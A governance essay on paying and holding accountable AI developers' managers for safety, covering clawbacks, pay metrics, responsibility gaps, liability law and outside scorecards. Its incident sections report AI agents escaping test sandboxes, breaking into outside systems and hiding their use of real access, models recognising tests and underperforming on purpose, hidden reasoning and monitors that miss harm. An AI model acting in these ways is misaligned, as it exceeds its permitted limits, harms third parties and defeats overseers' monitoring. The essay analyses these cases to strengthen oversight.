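Clawback has two other gaps that matter for AI developers. First, it normally covers incentive pay, but the largest holdings at a company like Anthropic are founders' shares, which the founders didn't receive as a bonus. A board could reach those shares only if the founders agreed in advance to put some of them at risk. Second, a new employer can make up the loss. When Boeing hired Jesus Malave as finance chief in 2025, it gave him $7 million in cash to offset shares he had lost to a clawback at his previous employer. Boeing didn't link that clawback to safety or misconduct, but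 a rival AI company could make a similar payment to a star researcher. AI companies compete hard for such people, and an executive who expects a rival to cover her losses has much less reason to fear a clawback.

Fixed pay suits the safety officer, the testers and the internal auditors. This follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice on splitting jobs. After the 2008 crisis, bank regulators similarly asked banks to pay risk staff independently of the business they oversee. A flat salary gives the safety officer no financial reason to approve a bad release, but also none to hurry a good one, so the board should check whether the officer's delays produce useful information.

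A safety officer's pay isn't fixed if most of it comes in the company's shares. Cash would solve this, but a developer whose shares may triple in value will struggle to hire good people with cash alone. It could instead give the officer a grant of the same value in a broad investment fund. The grant might have to be larger to make up for losing the chance of a huge gain. The extra expense seems worthwhile for the few people whose signature can stop a release.

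### What to measure

A developer that still wants a weighted target should base it on things that managers control and auditors can verify. Each measure below shows whether people did work that makes safety more likely, though none shows that a model is safe.

| Measure | What to reward | How to keep it honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overdue fixes | Closing serious safety problems by the agreed date | Someone outside the team sets the date and confirms the fix |
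| Overrides recorded | Writing down every decision to go against safety advice, with reasons | Auditors look for overrides that nobody recorded |
| Tests finished before release | Completing the planned tests while the result can still change the decision | The plan is final before testing starts |
| Answers to testers' doubts | A written reply before launch | Auditors ask the testers whether the reply dealt with the point |
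| Safeguard drills | Noticing quickly when auditors switch off a filter in a test system | Auditors choose the time and don't announce it |

The company should reward managers for recording when they override the safety officer, but not for having few overrides. Few overrides may mean that managers follow the officer's advice, or that the officer has learned not to give advice they would reject.

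Tying pay to the number of reported incidents is the worst option, because a manager can lower the number by discouraging reports, and her team will probably understand what she wants without being told. The number of tests run is a poor measure too, since a team can run hundreds of easy ones. A model's score on the company's own safety tests is also unreliable, because the research head can train the model on similar questions until the score means little. And if managers earn more when a model refuses more requests, they may end up with one that refuses biology students' questions but still helps a persistent attacker.

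A pay formula can't capture everything that matters for safety. Haggerty advises pay committees to use judgement when they can't credibly measure the results of AI adoption, and the same applies to AI safety. The board's safety committee should make that judgement after talking to the testers and auditors, who provide much stronger evidence than a manager's own account of her year.

### The case against safety-linked pay

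Some critics would leave safety out of pay altogether. Their best argument comes from the two-task model. If nobody can measure safety well, paying for it draws effort towards whatever the company can measure, such as closing tickets, and away from the harder work of thinking about what might go wrong. A target may also give a false impression that the board has dealt with the problem. Executives nearly always meet such targets, so shareholders could pay more for the same behaviour. And a manager who once delayed a launch because it was the right thing to do may start to consider how the delay would affect their pay.

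Executives paid in shares also already lose money after some accidents. The performance shares that Boeing granted its executives in 2023 paid nothing at the end of their three-year period because cash flow fell far below the target. Boeing names the production slowdown after the Alaska Airlines accident as one of the main reasons. Its executives lost more pay this way than they have under any safety target.

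These are good objections to a weighted target, and a developer that can give safety only a 10% weight in an annual bonus should probably leave it out. They are weaker against gates and forfeits, which don't require anyone to measure how safe a model is. An auditor only has to establish whether the tests were complete, or whether a manager hid a result.

The argument about shares works best for a company like Boeing, whose accidents are much easier to trace than an attack planned with a model's help. Flat pay, which the critics prefer, isn't really available, because executives at AI developers already own enormous stakes that reward growth. If a board leaves safety out of their pay, they still have a very strong financial incentive to pursue growth and none to pursue safety.

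The simplest change is to stop paying anyone for hitting a launch date. In the Thursday case, the product head could get the same bonus for a successful release this week or two weeks later. He would still want to launch, because customers are waiting and a rival may get there first, but granting the tester's request would no longer cost him money.

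## Judging managers when a model's behaviour could not be foreseen

Taking shares from a manager who broke the rules is fair only if the board can tell a breach from an honest mistake. Suppose the developer in the Thursday case waits the extra two weeks. The tester finds nothing further, the chief executive and the safety officer sign off, and a month after release the model does something dangerous that none of her scripts tested for. The board must then decide whether the safety officer did his job badly or was unlucky.

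People normally blame someone for a harm only if that person could have prevented it and either knew or should have known that it might happen. A safety officer may meet neither condition if nobody at the company predicted the model's behaviour and the officer could only delay the model. But nobody can fully predict what these models do, so if ignorance always excused safety officers, they would be accountable only for harms that everyone foresaw.

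### Many hands, responsibility gaps and crumple zones

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to find anyone morally responsible for the result. Thompson, like Bovens after him, would judge each person by their own contribution, and would accept ignorance as an excuse only if it wasn't negligent. Thompson rejected the usual shortcuts of blaming whoever is at the top, which tends to become a ritual in which a leader accepts full responsibility without further consequences, and blaming everybody, which obscures who contributed most.

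Some failures don't come from a single mistake, such as the release in which five people and a committee each acted fairly sensibly but nobody decided whether the test result crossed the limit. In a 2014 article, Thompson proposed making particular people responsible for the design of the process. At an AI developer, that would be whoever wrote the vague mandate, or knew it was vague and didn't change it. This seems fair, because it is much easier to foresee how a badly designed approval process will fail than how a model will.

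The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because their makers can't predict what the machines will do and so can't justly be blamed, and there is nobody else to blame. One reply is that managers know a model is unpredictable when they release it, just as someone who lets a strange dog loose in a playground knows it might bite. But every advanced model is unpredictable to some degree, so on this argument alone managers would be to blame for anything any model did. Judging them also requires a standard for which risks a careful manager may take.

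Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that there is a responsibility gap, because people can respond to a harm without blaming anyone, for example by demanding an explanation or a change in behaviour. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divide Matthias's single gap into four: culpability, the duty to explain oneself to others, the duty of public bodies to answer to citizens, and the duty to prevent harm. Their distinction is probably the most useful reply for a company. After an accident that nobody could have predicted, perhaps no one is culpable, but the safety officer still owes the board an explanation and someone still has to stop it happening again.

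The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite mistake, which is blaming people for failures they had little power to prevent. In a 2019 paper, she uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where this happens to the person closest to an automated system. Blaming that person protects the system and the company that built it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

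A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone, but they also faulted Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers. The case supports Elish's argument, but also the usual reply to it, that the person nearest the accident may really have been careless. A safety officer who signed the release is an obvious crumple zone in Elish's sense. Comparing what he is blamed for with the decisions he had the power to make can show whether the blame is fair.

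### Models that got out of their tests

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 looks more foreseeable when one considers the events before the last step. In that step, OpenAI's test agents left their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, through a software flaw that nobody had known about. But OpenAI's models had already reached the web by 26 May, and an internal team had noticed, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. In early July, agents compromised an internal system called Artifactory and caused an outage, which OpenAI lists in its technical report among the events before the break-in. Washenko (2026) reports in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* that the people who handled the outage didn't know the significance of what colleagues had seen earlier.

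Nobody could have identified the flaw in advance, but at least one person at OpenAI knew from late May that the models were getting out of the sandbox. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI had also deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. That can be a sound decision, but it makes the sandbox more important, and it is unclear who approved relying on this sandbox with those safeguards off.

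OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", but its account has very little about the people who could have acted on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the account contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. If the team in May had good grounds for thinking the behaviour harmless, a board should excuse it. If the team told a manager and was ignored, the board should discipline the manager. If the team had no idea whom to tell, the board should ask who was supposed to have set up a way to report such things.

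Reorganisations make these questions harder to answer. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI split its preparedness work between several teams days after it disclosed the break-in. The person responsible for cyber risk in May might therefore have had a different job by August.

Managers are also accountable for what they do after they learn of behaviour they could not have foreseen. According to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language wiki and a number of other sites, and the company chose not to disclose this until journalists found out. The company may have had a defensible reason for staying quiet, but this was a human decision, and the board can judge it like any other.

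During cybersecurity tests earlier in 2026, Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations, and a later search found a fourth incident. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have known until afterwards. The models had internet access, although they had been told they did not. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments it was using, knew about this access. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. It is unclear who, if anyone, had to approve the whole set-up.

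The problem could have been found with little effort. Anthropic lists checks that could have helped, such as testing every route to the internet before starting and monitoring the logs while the tests ran. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company adds that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, but the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. This makes it hard to argue that nobody could have known.

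Anthropic wrote that, in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture", it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. A blameless postmortem looks for causes rather than fault, so that engineers will admit what they did. This is a good way to fix a sandbox, but it is also the collective answer that Thompson distrusted, and it leaves the board without knowing which manager should have made sure that somebody checked. Casar (2026), a US congressman, asked Anthropic who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the test environments' network logs. He was also still waiting to hear whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, when the company began its own review.

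An outside investigation may do better. Anthropic has given METR access to its employees, who may share confidential information, and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR can therefore ask employees what they knew and when, which it couldn't do from a written report.

The company's diagnosis also changed. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers want). By September it had concluded that the models tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet, and would do harm to complete a task. A board that had settled the blame in August would probably have questioned the people who ran the tests, but not those who trained the models and judged them safe enough to test without safeguards.

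Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier reports on its models. It didn't expect the faults to be this severe, and its audits before release didn't reveal that they would be. A manager could fairly say that the severity surprised him, but not that nobody had seen this kind of behaviour before.

### Tests that models recognise, and training that goes wrong

Managers can't plead ignorance of a danger that their own company has described in writing. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and may deliberately do badly in tests of dangerous abilities. Whoever approved that report knew that a test finding no dangerous abilities might be weak evidence that a model lacks them.

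It is fairer to ask what else that manager relied on. Anthropic says it will maintain lines of argument that don't depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring models while people use them. But when it tried some of its new monitors on the incidents, those that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst one, because the reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught it reliably. An officer who had only the after-the-fact monitors and assumed they covered the weakness in the tests would have been wrong, though he could hardly have known that before September.

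Training errors can also make the evidence about a model's behaviour less reliable. Anthropic found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its runs to train on the model's written reasoning. The company tries hard to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. A manager who checks the written reasoning for cheating could then see fewer signs of it, even though the model cheats as much as before.

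OpenAI researchers had warned in March 2025 that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" can teach it to hide them. So Anthropic's managers knew what training on the reasoning could do, even if they did not foresee the misconfigurations. It is unclear who approved the settings. A board would need to ask whether anyone was responsible for checking, before each run, that no reward or penalty could be applied to the model's reasoning.

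In April, Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for various faults. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training too long.

In this case, the reviewers seem likely to take the blame for a failure they had little control over. Anthropic says it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and that a person had to decide what to do about every warning. A reviewer with a long queue will dismiss some warnings that deserve a closer look. Anthropic has sensibly tightened the criteria for dismissing a warning in response, but the manager who set the pace should have to explain how many warnings he thought each reviewer could handle.

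### What a clean test result can support

A manager can also be at fault for what he concluded from the tests. Suppose the tester runs 300 independent trials and the model gives no dangerous help in any of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^300. The usual method is to find the highest p that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

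If a model completes 300 test trials without failing, it could still, at 95% confidence, fail up to about 1% of the time, or 10,000 times in a million runs. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. When no trial fails, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Clean, independent trials | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in a million runs |
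| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

No developer will have a biologist grade 3 million answers, so testing alone can't justify a release when the possible failures are rare but have terrible consequences. The safety officer also has to rely on filters, limits on access and monitoring.

The limit also depends on the trials being independent. If the 300 trials are 30 scripts run ten times each, and the model tends to answer the same script in the same way, she has closer to 30 trials. The number of useful trials also falls if the model recognises 270 of the 300 as tests and behaves well for that reason. Only the other 30 show how it acts when it believes the situation is real, so the limit goes back up to 9.5%.

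Anthropic's incidents show how much the chance of finding a behaviour in testing depends on the situation tested. Its first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model broke into an outside system, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 300 of those runs would have had just over a 1% chance of including even one. But when Anthropic simulated elements of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

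Anthropic says it had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. Repeating the existing tests more times would not have helped.

An officer who told the board that the model had "passed" would have misled it, even if no harm ever followed. He would have done his job properly by reporting that the model had no failures in 300 trials, that its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, that there was some suspicion it had detected the testing, and which situations nobody had tried. Directors might find that report less reassuring, but they would know what risks they were accepting.

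### Settling the terms in advance

Hindsight makes almost any accident look predictable, so a company should decide before a release what its managers will answer for. In the Thursday case, the decision record might run to two pages:

1. **What nobody knows.** The scripts imitate an attacker who gives up after an hour. No one has tried a patient user, or a user with a second model to help.
2. **Who accepts the residual risk.** The record gives two names, the chief executive's and the safety officer's, and a date. "Leadership" doesn't count.
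3. **What reopens the decision.** An outside researcher gets past the filters, a filter stops running for more than a day, or a harder test gives a worse result. Someone has to be watching for each of these.
4. **When the approval expires.** It lapses after 90 days, or sooner if the company gives the model new tools. If nobody renews it, access narrows automatically.
5. **Who reviews an incident.** Someone who didn't sign the approval compares what happened with the record.

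Release approvals rarely expire. Most companies review a release only when something goes wrong, so a manager has to volunteer the bad news. If an approval has an expiry date, the model is restricted unless someone renews it, which gives the people who want to sell it a reason to update the evidence.

A reviewer can then judge an incident without guessing at anyone's state of mind:

| What the record shows | What to judge | Likely result for the manager |
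| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk was on the list and the manager accepted it | Whether the safeguards and the benefits justified accepting it | None if the reasons hold up |
| The risk was missing, but an ordinary check would have found it | How carefully the company looked | Lower pay or a change of duties |
| The risk was missing and no reasonable check would have found it | Whether the process needs a new test | None |
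| A finding that should have reopened the decision came in, and nobody acted | Who received it and what they did | Forfeited shares or dismissal |
| The record is false or incomplete | Who knew | Dismissal |

OpenAI's warning in May would probably have belonged in the fourth row if the company had had such a list. Without one, the reviewer has to argue about how alarming the warning should have seemed at the time.

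Anthropic's Risk Reports are the closest public example of this. Under its policy, the company must set out in each report which threats it considered and why, the evidence about every model covered, and the safeguards in place and how well they work. It must also state the remaining risk from each threat and explain whether the benefits justify it. Finally, it must describe any safeguards that lapsed or changed since the last report, and say whether its decisions to start using new models internally still seem reasonable given what it has learned since.

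Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misaligned models on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It also lists four ways the case could be wrong, one of which is that abilities might change suddenly as models grow. If an accident happens, a reviewer can find the claim that failed and ask how strong the evidence for it was.

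The August report has already corrected the one from February. Filters against dangerous biology questions had been off for the contractors who rate Anthropic's models, and the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic has since raised its rating of February's risk from very low to low. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging of suspicious questions, so no one could have noticed the problem from the logs. This partly excuses the failure, but it still belongs in the second row because a list of everyone with access to the models would have included those contractors.

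Outside reviewers have found the reports less convincing than the company does. METR (2026) concluded in May that the February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from models that automate research. In October METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes that review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but made no redactions.

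The reports have some gaps as a record for judging managers. Approvals don't lapse if the next report is late. The policy lists only one finding that would reopen a decision, a big jump in a model's abilities, and leaves out others such as a filter failure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also thinks a month between the date a report covers and its publication is quite a long time at the current pace.

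The public reports also give little detail about who disagreed. Anthropic published a review in which one of its own models checked the August draft against internal messages. The review disclosed that the decision to raise the company's assessment of misalignment risk to low was "genuinely contested", with senior people on both sides. A board would want to know who they were and what they argued. If the risk turns out to have been higher, the people who said so deserve credit, and it would help to know what they had noticed.

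### Reasonable steps in British banking

Britain has turned a similar idea into law for bankers. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, was meant to make both excuses harder to use.

Every senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, a short document setting out what he personally answers for, and the bank keeps a map showing how the statements fit together. Regulators can penalise a manager if they show that the bank broke a rule, that he was responsible for that part of the business at the time, and that he didn't take the steps someone in his position could reasonably have been expected to take. Under their guidance, regulators consider what a competent manager would have done in that post at that time,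 which is meant to keep hindsight out.

Parliament originally put the burden of proof on the manager. The government dropped this before it took effect, so a regulator must now prove that the manager's steps fell short. An AI developer writing its own rule could divide the burden. The safety officer would have to produce a record made at the time, and the board would then have to identify a reasonable step the officer failed to take. This is fair to an officer who kept the record, and it gives officers a strong reason to keep one.

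Regulators have brought few cases against senior managers for poor oversight, and the best-known penalties have mostly been for personal misconduct. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. He acted deliberately, so the case is little help in judging managers for failures they could not foresee.

The case of Carlos Abarca shows that a manager can be penalised for not properly checking a supplier's assurance, without being expected to predict which part of a system would fail. Abarca was chief information officer of the bank TSB when it moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018, and many of them then had serious trouble using their accounts. The supplier had confirmed in writing that it would be ready. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620 because he hadn't made sure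 that TSB adequately examined whether that confirmation was justified before relying on it.

Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular is close to this. Under the standard in the Abarca case, a manager in charge of cybersecurity tests should have asked for proof that the test environment was sealed. He could reply that in January, when the earliest of the four incidents happened, few people expected a model to attack a real company by mistake. That defence gets weaker with each disclosure. After OpenAI announced its break-in on 21 July, any competent manager would have checked his own test environments. Anthropic started checking two days after the announcement.

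The statements of responsibilities may matter more than the fines. An AI developer could adopt the same practice with very little work, by writing one page for each risk owner and issuing a new dated version after every reorganisation. The board could then find out who was responsible for cyber tests on 26 May without interviewing anyone.

### Officers in American courts

American law sets a much lower standard. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware corporations. In January 2023, a Delaware judge ruled in a shareholder suit against McDonald's that officers have a duty of oversight, as directors do. The shareholders accused the company's former head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about their own areas, and to act on warning signs or report them upwards. They are liable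 only if they acted in bad faith, for example by knowingly ignoring a warning. The case ended that March without a finding that the former head of human resources was liable.

A safety officer who had no warning of a model's behaviour faces little risk of liability under this ruling, even if he was careless. The risk is greater for an officer who read a tester's note about it and deliberately suppressed the note. Officers owe this duty to the company, and shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so the duty gives no direct remedy to a third party whom the model harmed.

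The two best-known cases against security chiefs were also about what they told people. Hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers in 2016, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier breach. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements to keep quiet. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime. He got three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. Prosecutors didn't charge him with failing to prevent the theft.

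Russian hackers used network software made by SolarWinds to get into US government departments in 2020. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company and its security chief, Tim Brown, in 2023, arguing that they had misled investors about the company's weak security. A judge threw out most of the case in 2024 but allowed the claims about a security statement on the company's website to continue. The regulator dropped the remaining claims in November 2025.

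Sullivan's conviction should worry anyone who hides an incident. In the SolarWinds case, the claim that survived was about a gap between what the company said publicly and what its staff knew. That case is more awkward than Sullivan's because the regulator quoted employees' frank internal messages about poor security, which might lead a cautious lawyer to conclude that a safety officer should write down as few doubts as possible. A company can instead avoid the gap by making its public statements as frank as its internal ones, and California's rule against misleading safety statements gives large developers another reason to do so.

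### Whether personal liability helps

The argument for making managers personally liable is that they pay more attention to dangers they will be held responsible for. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the Senior Managers Regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. This is encouraging, but firms are unlikely to criticise their supervisor's rules when it surveys them, and nobody has shown that the regime prevented a bank failure.

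Fear of liability may also lead a safety officer to commission ten reports where two would do, and to list every conceivable risk so that he can later point to the one that occurred. A list of 200 unknowns doesn't help a board decide what to do. The decision record should therefore have a length limit and rank the unknowns, and a reviewer should give no credit for listing a risk that nobody tried to reduce.

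Scapegoating is harder to prevent because it benefits everyone else involved. At Sullivan's sentencing, the judge asked why prosecutors hadn't charged Uber's former chief executive, who had known about the payment. An AI developer that dismisses its safety officer after an accident can say it has acted, while the people who set the launch date and the testing budget keep their positions. A board can make this harder by requiring any review of the safety officer to also cover everyone who shared the decision or refused the officer resources.

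Aviation has a workable compromise called "just culture". European rules protect staff from punishment for honest mistakes that are consistent with their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or deliberate violations. This has kept pilots and engineers reporting their own errors. At an AI developer, testers and overworked reviewers should have this protection in full. Senior managers should have less, because they decide how much time and money everyone else gets for checking.

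Personal liability can also make hiring harder. In a 2024 survey of 1,600 security chiefs by the security company Proofpoint, about two-thirds said they worried about personal liability, and 72% said they wouldn't join an organisation that didn't offer insurance against it. Some of them might take the job anyway, but very few people understand both frontier models and risk management, and most of those who do could earn as much in research without signing anything. If the terms are too harsh, the company may end up with an officer who is either reckless or too junior to understand the personal risk.

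A company should probably be strict with its safety officer about honesty but lenient if he fails to predict what a model will do. The officer would lose shares, and perhaps his job, for hiding a result, ignoring a finding that should have reopened a decision, or approving a release without the required checks. For anything else, the company would pay his legal costs and insure him as far as the law allows. The cover should continue for years after he leaves, since a model he approved may still be in use when someone finds out what it can do.

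## Testing whether the arrangement works in practice

A developer can appoint a safety officer, give them a reporting line to the board, keep careful decision records, and still release every model on schedule. A director or regulator checking whether the arrangement works has to distinguish three levels of proof: that the company wrote the arrangement down, that people followed it, and that it changed a decision.

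In the Thursday case, a framework that requires the safety officer's signature meets only the first level. A signature dated Wednesday evening meets the second, although he may have signed without reading the tester's note. The third level requires comparing the launch plan before his review with what the company released. If last week's plan opened the model to everyone, but after he read the note the company released it with biology questions limited to vetted researchers, his review probably made a difference.

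Most public research stays at the first level, because documents are what companies publish.

### How SaferAI scored the written promises

The study by Stelling and colleagues, run by the non-profit SaferAI, is the most detailed comparison of these documents. It uses 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups, including governance. For each criterion, a company scores 0% if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Scores of 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% cover the levels in between. A company scores lower for writing "we may consider" than for writing "we will". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

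The median governance score was 20%. These are the totals, with three of the criteria behind them:

| Company | Governance | Executive risk officer | Board oversight | Internal audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | 38% | 25% | 10% or less | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 25% | 10% or less | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 0% | 10% or less | 0% |
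| Amazon | 21% | 0% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Naver | 18% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% |
| Magic | 10% | 0% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Cohere | 7% | 25% | 10% or less | 0% |

Eight of the twelve companies scored 0% for having an executive risk officer, so the median is also 0%. Anthropic scored well because its policy lists the officer's duties, though the researchers couldn't tell whether he is meant to make decisions or challenge them.

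A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written on each governance criterion would score 75%. It would combine Anthropic's officer, OpenAI's advisory group and board committee, G42's outside audits and NVIDIA's safety drills. The gap between that score and the median was the largest in any of the four groups of criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers could borrow governance practices from banking or aviation but mostly haven't, whereas some methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. They also suggest that some companies score highly because their models are weaker, so they can promise more with less chance of having to deliver.

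METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds accountability provisions in all twelve companies' policies. This is consistent with SaferAI's median score of 20%, because METR records whether a policy covers accountability, while SaferAI scores how much the policy commits the company to. A board therefore learns very little from being told that its company's framework covers accountability.

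The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, so G42's second place deserves some caution. A larger limitation is that the study scores documents rather than conduct. Google DeepMind may have internal AI risk auditors that its framework doesn't mention, and a company could score well for promising an audit and then hire a weak auditor. xAI promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report on them. Grok 4's results on cyber tests also exceeded limits in xAI's draft framework, and the final version, released a month later, no longer contained those limits.

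Some of the scores are also out of date. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten, dropping the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. According to Anthropic, version 3.2, from April 2026, gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews. OpenAI added its governance framework in May 2026. It is unclear whether either company would now score higher.

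xAI and Google DeepMind changed their frameworks while the study was under way, and both lost points. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind had written that new testing "will" update its safety arguments, and then wrote that monitoring "may" do so if the company thinks it necessary. Neither explained the changes clearly, unlike Anthropic, which published its reasons at length. An auditor should therefore keep a copy of the framework as it stood on the day of each release.

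### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also covers conduct that outsiders can see. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence from before 3 June 2026. For governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

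Those grades rest on only four indicators, one on the company's legal structure and three on whistleblowing, so Anthropic's B is weak evidence about who can stop a release. The whistleblowing findings are still useful. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and even the best companies scored at or near zero on investigating reports and checking that the system works. Reviewers found Meta's policy reasonable on paper, but they also found that Meta had actively enforced an agreement not to criticise the company. Meta therefore met the first level of proof, but its conduct was evidence against the second.

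The Index covers decision rights in a separate category, on safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and get an independent audit. The institute couldn't tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release against the executives' wishes. Its advice to OpenAI would give the Safety Advisory Group a veto, which is reasonable if the group's decisions can still be appealed, most obviously to the board's safety committee.

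These findings overlap with SaferAI's partly because the Index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for that category, although its own panel did the grading. A board shouldn't count them as two independent results. The Institute also can't verify what companies report about themselves, and only five of the nine companies answered its survey. The grades have a June cut-off, so they leave out OpenAI's July reorganisation and its break-in at Hugging Face.

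### Outside reviews of whether a company followed its procedures

The second level of proof should come from someone who checks the developer's records against its rules. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments of whether developers comply with their own frameworks remain limited, because most frameworks are new, little information is public, and there are no standardised external audits.

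Anthropic promises that an outside firm will review its procedures roughly once a year, and G42 promises an annual audit. Neither appears to have published a full report from one. The best public substitute is Anthropic's account of the first year of its policy, in which it admitted, among other things, that it finished some evaluations three days late, as AI Productivity reports. A three-day delay hardly matters for safety, but the admission shows that someone compared the due dates with the actual ones. Most developers haven't shown that they do this.

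METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports are more demanding, but they assess whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion about risk, not whether the company followed its procedure. A company could reach a right or wrong conclusion whether or not it followed every step.

Thezvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has announced it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators. These are outsiders who work inside a company, so they could watch the approval process as it happens, which readers of a published report can't do. How much the public learns will depend on the terms they work under. In SaferAI's study, all twelve companies scored 0% for promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Anyone relying on a review should therefore ask for the contract that set its scope and a list of the documents the reviewer requested but didn't get.

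### Six tests and the evidence to request

A director can request internal records at any time, and some regulators can demand them. These six tests need nothing that a well-run company wouldn't already have:

| Test | Evidence to request | How the answer can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has a safety concern delayed or changed a release? | The launch plan from before the safety review, and the release as it happened | Managers may plan an early date so that they can "delay" to the real one |
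| Who overrode safety advice? | Every written recommendation, next to the decision, the reasons and the signature | No overrides may mean harmony, or an officer who never objects |
| How long did the people deciding have the final results? | The times of the last test, the report, the signatures and the release | A long gap may mean that the company changed the model after testing it |
| How many months did a safety post stand vacant? | Dates of each appointment and departure, and who signed in between | A good deputy may have covered it; a filled post may have lost its powers |
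| Did the safety team get the resources promised? | Monthly requests for staff, money and chips, with the amounts approved and delivered | A team that expects a refusal stops asking |
| Does the emergency procedure work? | Drill logs with the time to notice, the time to restrict access, and the fixes | Staff who know the date will prepare for it |

The first test can also give credit to the wrong people. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" before the public launch on 9 July because the US government wanted time to assess it. The preview began on 26 June, so the company's records would show a safety delay of about two weeks. The delay may have been useful, but it doesn't prove that anyone inside OpenAI could have caused one. The request should therefore cover who first raised the concern.

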